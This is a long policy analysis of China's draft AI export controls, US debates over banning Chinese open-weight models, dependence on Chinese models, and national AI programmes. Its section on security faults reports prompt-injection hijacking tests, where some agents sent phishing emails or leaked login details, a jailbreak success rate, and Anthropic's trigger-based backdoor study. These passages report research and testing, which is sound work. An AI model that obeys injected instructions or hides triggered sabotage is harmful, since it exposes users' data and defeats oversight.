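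On 16 October, China's commerce ministry published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to a catalogue China has used since 2001 to control technology exports (商务部, 2026). Companies may not export the technologies the catalogue prohibits, and they need a licence to export those it restricts. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists several of the AI technologies. The ministry's spokesperson and Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, explained others.

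| Proposed treatment | Examples |
|---|---|
| Banned | Models trained on China's "core data"; advanced agents built mainly for defence, core government work or critical infrastructure; AI that writes and mutates malicious code |
| Licence needed | Models trained on "important data"; AI that helps find software flaws; some AI chip designs; fast connections for large clusters |
| Automatic licence | New open-source releases; Chinese companies' own computing centres abroad |
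| Outside the controls | Technology already public; online access through a website, app or programming interface; small models that run on users' devices |

"Core data" is the most sensitive category in Chinese data law, followed by "important data". A model trained on core data could not leave China, whatever its size, so presumably its developer couldn't publish its weights.

For other models, the draft's controls do not apply to weights once they are public. Publishing a new restricted model still counts as an export, but the ministry promises an automatic licence almost as soon as the developer reports the release.

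China's draft would regulate online access much less than the United States did in June. Washington treated a foreigner's use of Anthropic's models as an export, whereas the Chinese draft covers only technology that moves abroad. Alibaba would need a licence to install a restricted model in a Kenyan ministry's building, but not to let the ministry use the same model over the internet. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) suggests that this distinction could let Chinese developers keep expanding abroad while Beijing gains more oversight of sensitive technology transfers. The distinction also makes the draft least strict about online access, which China could later cut off, although nothing in the commerce ministry's explanation suggests that this was the purpose.

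The spokesperson said that most of the listed technologies have specific technical thresholds. Yuyuan Tantian mentions three: more than 10²⁶ computing operations, more than 2 trillion weights, and performance among the world's ten best. It does not explain whether a model has to meet one of them or all, which could decide whether the rules cover K3. With 2.8 trillion weights, K3 passes the second threshold but probably not the first. It uses only 104 billion of its weights for each token of text, and training takes about six operations per weight used, so reaching 10²⁶ operations would take about 160 trillion tokens, probably more than Moonshot used.

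The item on finding software flaws is also unclear. It could cover only tools built for that purpose, or also general models that are good at it, such as GLM-5.3. If it covers general models, every strong new Chinese model would need a licence, even if the ministry granted most licences automatically.

### What has happened since October

Companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies, including exports already under way, since the day the ministry published the draft. They must report the recipient, destination, purpose and expected value. The announcement requires companies to register the licensing of Chinese technology for use abroad, and they have apparently taken this to include open release. Yuyuan Tantian reported a week later that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then gone ahead with open releases and foreign licensing.

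That report comes from state media, which has an interest in showing that the system works smoothly. But Moonshot's behaviour is consistent with the report. The company published the weights of K3.1 Pro, which is well above the 2-trillion threshold, on 4 November, nineteen days after registration became compulsory.

The consultation closed on 15 November. The ministries do not appear to have published a final catalogue by early December, and the registration requirement continues until they do. So far, China has asked its developers to report open releases but is not known to have stopped any.

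In October CNAS published the analysis "A Closing Door on Open Weights?" and described the draft as a signal of "a potential shift" in Beijing's long support for open-weight models. The draft is more favourable to open release than that title suggests, but it would create a new point at which the government learns of each major release and could refuse it. The spokesperson said the ministries would adjust the catalogue as technology develops, so they could later withdraw the automatic licence without designing a new system.

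### Would Beijing use the power to refuse?

China still has good reasons to let its developers publish open models. Cheung and Wang argue that open release partly makes up for the country's lack of computing power, because developers around the world improve the models. It also helps Chinese chipmakers and supports the government's goal of providing AI to developing countries.

Another reason they give is that Chinese ministries, banks and the army can run open models offline on secret data. This is a weaker argument for open release, because the government could have developers give the weights to Chinese users without publishing them.

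A senior engineer at Z.ai told the researchers that publishing weights did little harm to China's security. He said that most foreigners lack the chips to use such models on a threatening scale, and that the United States, which has the chips, already has better models. His point about the United States holds only while Chinese models are behind. If a Chinese developer built the best model in the world, publishing it would help the United States, whose government has far more chips to run it on. Progress by Chinese developers could therefore make Beijing less willing to let them publish their weights.

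Fear of cyberattacks is the other likely reason for a change. According to AsiaOne, Anthropic's Mythos worried Beijing because it showed how AI could make attacks more powerful, and Chinese companies set out to build their own versions. A government that fears such models may not want criminals to be able to download one. Huang Li, a Chinese scholar, has proposed banning the publication of any model weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find weaknesses in computer systems.

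Refusing to publish models would be a clumsy way to put pressure on a particular country, though. Anyone can pass on weights once they are on the internet, so to withhold a model from India, China would have to withhold it from Brazil and everyone else too. A company that provides online access to a model, however, can refuse customers one country at a time.

Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that observers have expected a Chinese ban since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, yet open releases have continued. A general ban remains speculative, but delays or refusals for a few models with strong cyber abilities are more plausible, since the draft already singles out that kind of technology.

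### What could Washington ban?

Kimi K3's release in July led to calls for the United States to act against Chinese open models. Cheung and Wang report that by then discussion in Washington had turned to banning models by country of origin and requiring labels that disclose it.

CNAS (2026) argues for restrictions in an August article. It cites five reports on Chinese open models by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. One DeepSeek model complied with every request the centre made for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. CNAS also objects that Chinese developers smuggle chips and distil American models, that the Chinese military uses the resulting models, and that cheap Chinese models are driving out America's own open-source developers.

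The finding on safeguards is serious, but it is less specific to Chinese models than it seems, because people can strip the safeguards from American open models too. A ban in the United States also would not stop a criminal in another country from using a model file they already have. A ban would better address the complaint about lost customers, because that complaint concerns what American companies choose to use.

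Technology companies replied with an open letter opposing a ban on open weights. OpenAI, which sells mainly closed models, signed a few days later, according to CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*. The companies rejected the charge that Moonshot had built Kimi on stolen material. They described distillation as a normal technique and said that "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" should deal with unlawful copying. A letter on Microsoft's website (2026) argues that the United States will lead in AI only if open models spread throughout its economy. Microsoft rents out computers on which customers can run open models, so it gains from their spread whoever makes them.

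Closed-model developers do not all agree. OpenAI signed even though it had accused DeepSeek in 2025 of distilling its models. Anthropic has put more weight on the dangers. It has accused Chinese developers of distilling Claude, and its researchers have warned about GLM-5.3's cyber abilities. The strongest form of their concern applies to all open releases, including American ones, because open developers, unlike closed ones, can't cut off a customer who misuses a model. Anthropic's commercial motive is just as clear, since it loses any customer who moves to a free model.

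Export law would be of little use for a ban because it does not cover technology that anyone can already download. Cheung and Wang conclude that the US government has no legal tool to control published weights. This is true of the files themselves, but American law still applies to the companies and machines that use them. Congress could forbid federal agencies and their contractors to run Chinese models, forbid American cloud companies to offer them, or order Hugging Face to take them down.

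In 2024 the Commerce Department set a precedent in software when it used its powers over technology from hostile countries to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus programs in the United States. Antivirus software needs constant updates from its maker, so a ban on updates soon makes it useless, but a downloaded model keeps working without anything more from its developer.

A ban on downloading would also raise free-speech questions. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code as speech. It is unclear whether a court would extend this protection to a model's weights, a list of trillions of numbers that no person can read. A rule on government purchases would be the easiest to defend in court, and a criminal penalty for private users would be the hardest.

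None of this would stop a foreign government from getting the next Chinese model. If Hugging Face removed it, the developer could post it on ModelScope, a similar site run by Alibaba. K3's weights are 1.56 terabytes and take about three and a half hours to download over a gigabit connection. An American ban would do more damage abroad if it applied to cloud companies' foreign data centres, where many users of open models rent their chips.

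Washington can already slow Chinese open models more effectively by limiting the chips used to train them. Those limits affect every user of the next model, in every country, and require no new law on weights.

### Developers who stop publishing

When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough chips, including competitors, can sell the model as an online service and pay the developer little or nothing, depending on the licence. Developers therefore need a reason to publish other than income from selling the model.

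Z.ai kept its best model closed in 2024 and changed its mind after the success of DeepSeek's R1. Li Zixuan, a director at the company, said in an interview quoted by Cheung and Wang that an open model makes a developer famous, and that some of the people who hear of the developer then pay for its online service. He added that American customers don't accept online access from a Chinese company, so Z.ai has to release open models to enter that market.

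These motives may fade. A company that is already famous gains less from another free release, and one that has sold shares or borrowed heavily has to show revenue. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba has published most of its Qwen models but kept Qwen 3 Max for paying customers. Chinese media reported in January 2026 that Alibaba's engineers wanted to release weights in full, while managers cared more about income from online access.

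A developer can also delay releasing a model's weights, or release a weaker version. Moonshot sold access to K3.1 Pro for twelve days before it released the weights. A twelve-day delay hardly matters to a ministry, but a six-month delay would give paying customers a much better model than everyone else. Moonshot also reportedly weakened K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits before releasing it. Developers could weaken other skills too and still call the model open.

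Developers may also withhold model weights for safety reasons. Özcan and colleagues favour tiered release, in which a developer chooses between several degrees of openness rather than just fully open or closed. This could keep many ordinary models open while restricting the most dangerous ones. However, a state that wants open models to defend against cyberattacks would most need the restricted ones.

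### How good are the alternatives to Chinese models?

American and European developers also publish weights. OpenAI released two open-weight language models in August 2025, its first since 2019. Mistral, a French company, published Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion weights, that December. Swiss universities released Apertus along with its training data, which most open developers keep secret. Amazon's Ergo, released in December 2026, is the best American open model.

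Ergo makes it possible to estimate what the world would lose if Chinese developers stopped publishing open models. K3.1 Pro would still be available, and it is better than Ergo. Closed models reached K3.1 Pro's score on 1 September 2026. If Amazon kept publishing models about 175 days behind the frontier, as Ergo was on release, it would match K3.1 Pro in late February 2027 and then overtake it. States would wait a few months for an open model better than K3.1 Pro, and from then on new open models would be about six months behind the frontier on release instead of two or three.

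Amazon might not keep that pace, and one model is weak evidence of a trend. Meta published the leading open model in July 2024, but a year later Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it released. The American argument for open models also rests partly on competition with China, so if Chinese developers stopped releasing theirs, American companies would have less reason to give away models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

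With American open models, Washington would also regain a say in whether new ones are released. The government can't recall weights that Amazon has published, but it has much stronger powers before publication. The Commerce Department could send Amazon a letter like the one Anthropic received in June, but covering the weights themselves, which fit export law better than access to a running model does. Neither Washington nor Beijing could give Mistral such an order so easily, but Mistral trains its models on Nvidia chips and has to keep buying them.

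## Does adopting Chinese open models create dependence on China?

A Chinese developer cannot switch off, alter or monitor a copy of its model that runs on someone else's machines. But an adopter may still come to rely on China for future models, or for the chips, cloud services and loans that Chinese companies offer alongside their models.

### Two views of the same file

*Let's make China work for us, securely* (2026), a Hindustan Times opinion article, argues that a Chinese open model may leave India more independent than an American online service. If an Indian bank runs the model on GPUs in an Indian data centre, its data stays in the country and the developer cannot cut off the bank's access. The article compares the developer to a textbook author, who is not involved when someone abroad reads the book.

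Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American infrastructure, where one assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Airbnb has not paid any Chinese developer and has no contract with one, so Alibaba has no agreement it could cancel.

Those details come from an investigation that reached the opposite conclusion. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee warn that a model brings its developer's priorities and assumptions into every product built on it. Models are also harder to trace than equipment because companies adapt and rename them. CNAS (2026) argues that wide adoption gives Beijing leverage "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger".

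Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, makes a more persuasive case for lasting influence. She accepts that the developer loses control of a model's weights once someone downloads them. But she argues that adopters need the next release to keep up, and that the tools and skills they build around one family of models may make it hard to switch. Both sides can accept that loss of control, so the dispute is over how much else an adopter will need and whether only China can supply it.

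### Political slant in the weights

Chinese rules from 2023 require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". Developers comply partly by keeping sensitive material out of the training data and partly by filtering answers (Wang 2026, *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*). A downloaded model comes without the filters but keeps the effects of its training.

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, asked models about Chinese history and politics and counted how often their answers matched misleading Communist Party narratives. Its first test used 190 questions, according to iHLS. DeepSeek V3.1 matched the narratives in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

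In a later test with more questions, CAISI found that answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and even fewer in Spanish and Arabic. The two tests used different questions, so comparing their percentages does not show whether Chinese models are becoming more slanted.

Independent tests have had similar results. Wang cites three European assessments that found distorted answers about Russia's invasion of Ukraine as well as about China. She also describes a study by the research group China Media Project of a Ugandan chatbot fine-tuned from Qwen-3. The chatbot repeated Beijing's preferred narratives about China and softened criticism of Uganda's government. The softened criticism could have come from the Ugandan training data rather than from Qwen, but fine-tuning for a local language had not removed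 the narratives about China.

An experiment in the Indian article seems to contradict this. The same Chinese models gave censored answers on Chinese companies' servers but mostly neutral ones on other companies' servers. The results are compatible if the developers' filters do most of the censoring and the weights carry a weaker slant that would be easy to miss in English.

Adopters can try to train the slant out of a Chinese model. In 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained on about 40,000 prompts to answer questions the original avoided. Other companies tried and failed, according to the China Media Project, and some did not try. Retraining works best on topics the adopter thinks to check, such as Taiwan or Tiananmen, so a slight bias in summaries of trade disputes could go unnoticed for years.

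This influence is real, but it gives Beijing little bargaining power. Once a ministry has a copy of a model, Beijing cannot strengthen the slant in that copy or offer to remove it in exchange for a vote at the United Nations.

### Security faults and backdoors

CAISI, a centre within the standards agency NIST, also tests whether models are safe to build on. Its *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. In the hijacking tests, agents working on a task in a simulated environment encountered malicious instructions meant to divert them. Agents using R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model, were on average 12 times as likely to obey as those using leading American models. Some sent phishing emails or passed on login details. When testers used a common trick for getting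 round safeguards, R1-0528 answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

CAISI's choice of tests and headlines deserves some suspicion because the centre belongs to the Commerce Department, which also administers chip controls against China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. The government has since renamed the centre, and its duties, listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include ensuring American dominance of international standards.

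Still, the centre has also published results that favour a Chinese developer, which suggest that poor security is not a fixed feature of Chinese models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, hidden in emails, calendar events and documents, worked on the model. When software searched for attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open models, though not as long as American closed ones. The American models ran with their developers' extra filters on, while CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from its downloaded weights. An adopter could add its own filters.

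An ordinary weakness also gives China no special leverage, because any criminal can use it. A backdoor would be different, because it is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model sees a trigger known only to whoever planted it. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and a buyer who tested such a model only with the year 2023 would not have found it.

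There is no public evidence that a Chinese developer has planted a backdoor. The nearest finding comes from the American security company CrowdStrike, which reported in 2025 that R1 wrote seriously flawed code in 19 percent of ordinary tests, and in 27 percent when the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought the increase was more likely an unintended effect of political training than deliberate sabotage.

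To use a backdoor planted in a model, someone would have to get the trigger to it, and a model on an isolated network cannot send data out. The danger is greatest for agents that read outside email and can change code or move money. Closed models could contain backdoors too, as the Indian article points out, and their developers can change the models at any time.

### When the developer runs the model

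A ministry that uses DeepSeek's own app or online service instead of the weights gives up most of these protections. According to its privacy policy, DeepSeek stores users' data in China, where the government can demand it. In 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to a ByteDance affiliate in Beijing without their consent. DeepSeek can also change the service's answers overnight or refuse a customer.

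Using an Alibaba data centre in Singapore would not solve this, because Chinese law applies to Alibaba abroad too.

### The package China offers

Beijing presents openness as a matter of fairness. In official statements collected by Wang, it promises every country an equal right to develop AI and accuses some Western countries of using their technology monopolies to build a "moat". China's plans for AI cooperation also stress national sovereignty, which appeals to governments that dislike conditions on how they run their countries.

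China also has commercial and political aims. The State Council, China's cabinet, wants an open-source ecosystem with "international influence", according to the House Homeland Security Committee. The committee also quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy who recommended combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". That is the dependence Americans fear, but the recommendation came from academics and is not a government order.

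*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* (2026) describes a Chinese approach that runs from chips to applications. Huawei markets DeepSeek's models across Africa, according to CFG's *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*. Sharma reports that Huawei opened a cloud region in Egypt and launched an Arabic model with it. The company has also promised to train 300,000 people in Pakistan and 150,000 in sub-Saharan Africa, much as American companies run training on their own products.

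Malaysia came closest to adopting Chinese models and Chinese chips together. In May 2025 an official announced a national AI system that would run DeepSeek on Huawei chips, but the government withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. A week earlier, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had warned that using certain Huawei chips anywhere could break American export rules because of the technology used to make them, which gave Washington leverage even over a system made entirely of Chinese products.

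The parts of such a package differ greatly in who could stop them.

| Part | Who could stop it | What would happen |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on the adopter's own machines | Nobody abroad | The copy keeps working |
| The same weights on a non-Chinese cloud | The cloud company or its government | Service stops, but the adopter can move the model |
| The developer's online service | The developer or Beijing | Service stops at once |
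| A Huawei or Alibaba cloud region | The company, Beijing or the host state | Applications stop, and data may be hard to recover |
| Huawei chips the adopter owns | Huawei or Beijing, by withholding parts and software updates | The chips keep working but become harder to maintain |
| Chinese state loans | The lender | Building stops, but the debt remains |

Adopters often take only the first part. Malaysian officials have described Chinese open models as "something you can control", according to Sharma. In the United Arab Emirates, G42 and a state university built a model called K2 Think on Qwen in 2025, although G42 had promised to phase out Chinese hardware. In Axios's *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*, an Emirati official said his country wanted "strategic autonomy through international collaboration with trusted partners". For Europe, CFG warns that uncritical use of Chinese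 models "simply substitutes one dependency for another".

### Is this Huawei's telecom business again?

American critics often compare Chinese open models to the telephone networks that the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE built around the world. Emily Weinstein, who works for a US congressional commission on China, told Axios that poorer countries could end up with a "Huawei model on steroids", relying on Chinese infrastructure that does not work with American systems.

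Leaving those networks was expensive. Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from rural American networks. According to Sharma, approved costs then reached $4.98 billion, and the work is still unfinished after six years.

Ethiopia's experience shows how a buyer can lose bargaining power. In 2006 ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in Chinese state credit for a national network, without asking it to open its economy. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But Ethiopia had awarded the contract without competition and came to depend on one supplier, so it split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei.

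The UAE's failed talks over American F-35s suggest that an installed network can influence a government without any threat from Beijing. But there is no publicly confirmed case of China spying through a Huawei backdoor, and Sharma gives no example of Beijing threatening to shut down a network to win a concession.

A model is easier to replace than a phone network, because an engineer can load different weights onto the same chips without visiting thousands of masts. Huawei also makes far too few AI chips to equip much of the world, whereas it could build as many base stations as its customers wanted.

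The comparison would be stronger if Chinese models ran well only on Chinese chips. In August 2025 DeepSeek adopted a number format that it said was designed for the next generation of Chinese processors, and chips from eight Chinese companies could run its main 2026 model on the day it was released. For now, though, adopters can use Chinese models without Chinese chips. Moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days, according to Sharma, and Kimi K3 ran on Nvidia and AMD chips from the start.

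Beijing also has reasons to be careful with its customers. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that China's industrial strengths in AI are worth much less if other countries close their markets. Cutting off one country would alarm the rest, as the Fable order alarmed America's allies.

### What would it cost to switch?

Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, counts more than 100,000 models on Hugging Face derived from Qwen. She describes a feedback loop in which wide use brings improvements, which attract more users. Many of the derivatives are only compressed or lightly edited copies, so the count overstates how much work would be lost if people stopped using Qwen. It does show that programmers can find plenty of examples and ready-made tools for Qwen.

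An adopter that switches models can keep most of its own work, including its documents, training examples and test questions. The common programs for running open models accept requests in the same format whichever model they run. But the adopter has to rewrite some prompts, check that the new model uses its tools correctly, and repeat its tests. It also has to redo any fine-tuning, because weights added to one model by a method such as LoRA do not work with another.

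Suppose a ministry replaces the model behind ten applications, and adapting and testing each one takes two engineers three weeks. Fine-tuning and a security review each add ten person-weeks, for a total of 80. At $2,500 per person-week, the switch would cost $200,000, about an eighth of what the ministry in the earlier example would pay each year to rent its 64 chips. Eight engineers could finish in ten weeks, which is consistent with the House Homeland Security Committee's warning that replacing a model can take months.

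Any upgrade requires much of this work. If moving to the next Kimi would take 50 person-weeks, switching to a different model family would take only 30 more, at a cost of $75,000. Replacing hardware is far more expensive. A ministry that had to buy 64 new chips at $30,000 to $50,000 each would pay $1.9 million to $3.2 million.

Switching models would be harder for a government with thousands of applications, or with agents that staff have spent years adjusting to one model's behavior. Some offices might not even know that a product they bought contains Qwen. A government could make switching easier by keeping a list of the models in the software it buys and running a second model through the same tests each year.

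Competition between suppliers limits what any of them can demand. Kimi K3's licence requires large hosting companies to negotiate separate terms with Moonshot, but if Moonshot asked too much, they could offer GLM or DeepSeek instead. Meta's Llama licence also has a restrictive commercial clause. Switching between Chinese models would not protect hosts from the Chinese government, which has authority over all three developers and has already drafted export controls on AI. Ethiopia had the same problem when it divided its network between two Chinese companies.

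Protection from Beijing requires a supplier outside China, such as Amazon or Mistral. Relying on one would currently set most ministries back a few months.

Singapore uses both American and Chinese models. Its national AI programme has built versions of SEA-LION, its model for South-East Asian languages, on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama as well as on Qwen. Sharma suggests watching whether the region keeps mixing the two countries' models. If it stopped because its tools and engineers had become tied to Chinese models, she would expect today's shallow dependence to deepen.

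## What remains exposed after a state has the weights?

A state that runs a good open-weight model on its own chips still depends on others for new chips, software updates, newer models and the closed models that are best at cyber defence. Losing access to most of these would hurt only after months or years, whereas losing a rented cloud would hurt within hours. An attack on the data centre would also hurt within hours, as it did for Amazon's customers in the Gulf in March 2026.

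### What others can still deny

| What the state still needs | Who can deny it | How soon it would hurt | What would soften the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement chips and memory | The United States, through export rules; Taiwan and South Korea, which make them | After a year or more, sooner if demand is growing | Spare chips, smaller models |
| Chip software and support | The chip designer or its home government | At the next serious fault, or when a new model needs an update | Saved copies of working versions, skilled engineers |
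| Chips rented from a foreign cloud | The cloud company or its home government | Within hours | The state's own chips for essential work |
| The best closed models for cyber defence | The developer or its home government | At once for teams that use them | Prompt patching, an open model for routine security work |
| New open models | The developers, Beijing or Washington | Over six months or more | Several model families, further fine-tuning |

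A ministry that owns its chips could manage for a long time without new ones. If 5 percent of its 64 chips broke for good each year, it would still have about 55 after three years, and eight are enough to run Kimi K3 for a small team. A spare eight-chip server would cost $240,000 to $400,000, at $30,000 to $50,000 per chip, and would replace the chips lost over two and a half years. The ministry couldn't stockpile memory separately, because the factory mounts it in the same package as the processor.

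Growing demand is a bigger problem than broken chips. If the ministry's use doubled every year, chips that just met demand at the start would meet half of it after one year and a quarter after two.

The main programs for running open models, such as vLLM, are open source, so a state can keep and change its own copies. But on Nvidia chips, these programs rely on Nvidia's CUDA software. If Washington stopped Nvidia from sending updates to a country, the installed version would keep running the current model, but the country would not get Nvidia's fixes for newly found security flaws and could not run new open models that needed a newer version. Switching to AMD would not help, because AMD is also American and Washington could block its updates too.

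A cloud can keep all its data in the country and still have a foreign operator. CNAS lists an "Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud" with a $3.54 billion budget and more than 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Abu Dhabi's government sponsors it and the data stays in the emirate, but the American company Oracle runs it. An order to Oracle could stop any model running there.

A good open model is least likely to be enough for cyber defence. Woodward and Rogoyski cite tests by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in which the best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best model 18 months earlier. A full attempt cost about £65. They also cite reports that other leading American developers have let the government approve customers for their most advanced systems, so a foreign agency could fail to get access even if there were no public order.

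Even so, much defensive work does not need the best model. Woodward and Rogoyski's examples are sorting through logs, deciding which flaws to patch first and reviewing code. Most successful intrusions still exploit unpatched systems, default passwords and other basic failings. A state with these failings would probably gain more from fixing them than from access to a better model.

### Shortages that nobody orders

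A war or blockade around Taiwan would stop new chips from reaching nearly everyone. A state that owned its chips could keep using them and would fall behind less than usual, because its competitors could not buy new ones either. A state that rented chips would be worse off, since cloud companies unable to expand could raise prices or keep the chips for themselves when contracts ended. The US government might also put American buyers first, as it did in its rules for H200 sales to China.

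Memory can run short without a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski describe existing shortages of AI chips and their memory, caused by demand from AI companies. A small country buying 64 chips has to compete with companies that order hundreds of thousands. South Korea or the United States could make such a shortage worse, but a dependent state would see much the same delays and higher prices either way.

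Clancy and Naugle model a country's AI capacity as growing until one of its inputs runs out, and note that electricity, cooling water, chips and skilled workers take different amounts of time to add. The ministry's 64 chips would draw about 100 kilowatts, which a diesel generator could supply. The 190,000 chips for the country of 50 million in the earlier example would need a power station and use about 2.3 billion kilowatt-hours a year.

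Expensive electricity would do less harm than waiting years for a grid connection. European industry pays roughly twice as much for electricity as American industry, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. But an extra five cents per kilowatt-hour would add about $115 million to the country's annual bill, which is 2 to 3 percent of the cost of renting the chips.

### The attacks on Gulf data centres

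Before dawn on 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. The United States and Israel had begun attacking Iran a few days earlier. The Uptime Institute called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a large cloud provider (Tom's Hardware, *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*). The damage disrupted banking, payments and ride-hailing across the Gulf for more than 24 hours, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

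AWS divides each of its regions into at least three separate zones, so that the others can take over if one fails. But Chan (2026) explains in *Iran's revenge* that the zones in a region are all within 100 kilometres of each other. That is far enough apart to protect the region from a fire or a local power cut, but not from a wave of drones. Two of the three zones in the UAE went offline at once. In Bahrain, a second zone failed in April, which took down the whole region.

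On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in its Bahrain region or only in one of the UAE zones (Markovic, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, 2026). Most customers had already moved, using backups or data they could still reach. AWS said it had "exhausted every option" for customers who had not moved their data out of Bahrain in time (Geo News, *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres*, 2026).

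According to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, it is highly likely that Iran chose its targets in the UAE deliberately. Iran probably did not know whether American or Israeli forces used them, but it could expect the strikes to frighten investors, disrupt daily life and use up its neighbours' air defences.

In April a general in Iran's Revolutionary Guards published satellite images of the planned AI campus near Abu Dhabi and said Iran would strike it if the United States bombed Iranian power and desalination plants. Iran used other countries' AI compute as leverage despite having little of its own.

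The UAE is now considering replacing its planned single campus of ten square miles with smaller sites across the country, some underground, with air defences and duplicate equipment, according to Reuters sources quoted by Stan (2026) in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*. Reuters could not establish whether the government had approved the plan or what it would cost. Semafor's *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* notes that hardened buildings cost more. Splitting the compute across sites would hardly affect inference, but it would make large training runs harder.

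Builders have finished the first two buildings of the UAE-US AI campus, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. They provide 200 megawatts of capacity, 4 percent of the planned 5 gigawatts. Local investors remain keen on Gulf data centres, while some foreign investors are waiting, according to an adviser quoted in The Nightly's *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war* (2026).

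The strikes weaken the argument for keeping everything at home. A domestic data centre protects a government from foreign courts and cloud companies, but it may put all its systems within range of one enemy. RUSI points to Ukraine, which expanded its digital public services under Russian attack, and to Estonia's "data embassy", which holds copies of government data abroad. Weights are the easiest part of an AI system to copy abroad because they are only files. To run the copy, a government would also have to arrange for chips in another country before a war.

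### What national programmes have bought

A researcher writing in Lawfare counted roughly 40 government-backed AI projects in November 2024 and nearly 130 by January 2026. By June there were 184 in 67 countries, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), but 40 percent of those countries had only one.

When CNAS first published its Sovereign AI Index in April 2026, about 70 percent of the projects in it had a foreign partner. By the August update, the share had fallen to 63 percent. Four-fifths of these partnered projects, or about half of all projects, involve an American company. Nvidia's share of infrastructure projects also fell to 45 percent, from the 52 percent that the Carnegie Endowment quoted in June.

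These declines probably overstate the move towards independence. The index records what governments disclose, and they have not disclosed whose chips several new projects will use, including a Spanish AI centre for health and a shared computer at the University of Cape Town. A project with only domestic partners can also still need foreign hardware. The listed partners for South Korea's A.X K1, an open model with 519 billion weights, are all Korean, but its developers trained it on up to 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips.

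A.X K1 shows that a country can train a useful model of its own quite cheaply. Its main training run took about 73 days and would cost $6 million to $8 million even at the rental price of a newer B300, not counting staff, data and failed experiments. The run used about 2 trillion trillion operations, roughly 1/250 of the estimate for Grok 4. Countries now train about 40 percent of the model projects in the index from scratch, though about two-thirds of these models have fewer than 70 billion weights.

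Six programmes show how differently governments have approached the problem. Most of the table's figures come from Woodward and Rogoyski and from CNAS.

| | Scale | What it still needs from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | About $148 billion invested at home and abroad since early 2024; a 5-gigawatt campus planned | American chips, licences and operators |
| Saudi Arabia | More than $100 billion planned, with a target of 2.2 gigawatts | American chips and licences |
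| European Union | A target of €200 billion in investment; four or five "gigafactories" of about 100,000 chips each | Imported chips |
| India | A national mission of about $1.14 billion; 11 projects, more than any other country | Foreign chips and capital |
| Japan | With the UAE, nearly two-thirds of all disclosed investment in the index | Parts of a global supply chain |
| Kenya | A data-centre campus using geothermal power | Foreign partners, platforms and hardware |

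CNAS warns that the disclosed totals mix announcements, signed contracts and money already spent. The UAE has built the most ambitious programme, but its models have had a mixed reception. Users told DW (2026) that results from its Arabic model Jais were "surprisingly poor", and independent researchers said claims for its reasoning model K2 Think were overstated.

The EU's planned gigafactories would have 400,000 to 500,000 chips in total, fewer than the roughly 550,000 that the American company xAI already has at its Colossus 2 site. European governments signed AI contracts worth about $3.7 billion between 2013 and 2024, according to Stanford HAI, while private investment in American AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025 alone.

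*Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) reports India's budget, which also pays for models and language tools. If India spent it all on chips, it could buy roughly 23,000 to 38,000, enough for government offices and researchers but far too few for 1.4 billion people. Japan is paying for domestic models and compute in selected areas as a fallback, while Kenya is using cheap geothermal power to attract foreign data centres. Kenya's plan may bring jobs and tax revenue, but it gives the country more control over territory than over the chips or the service.

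### A layered strategy

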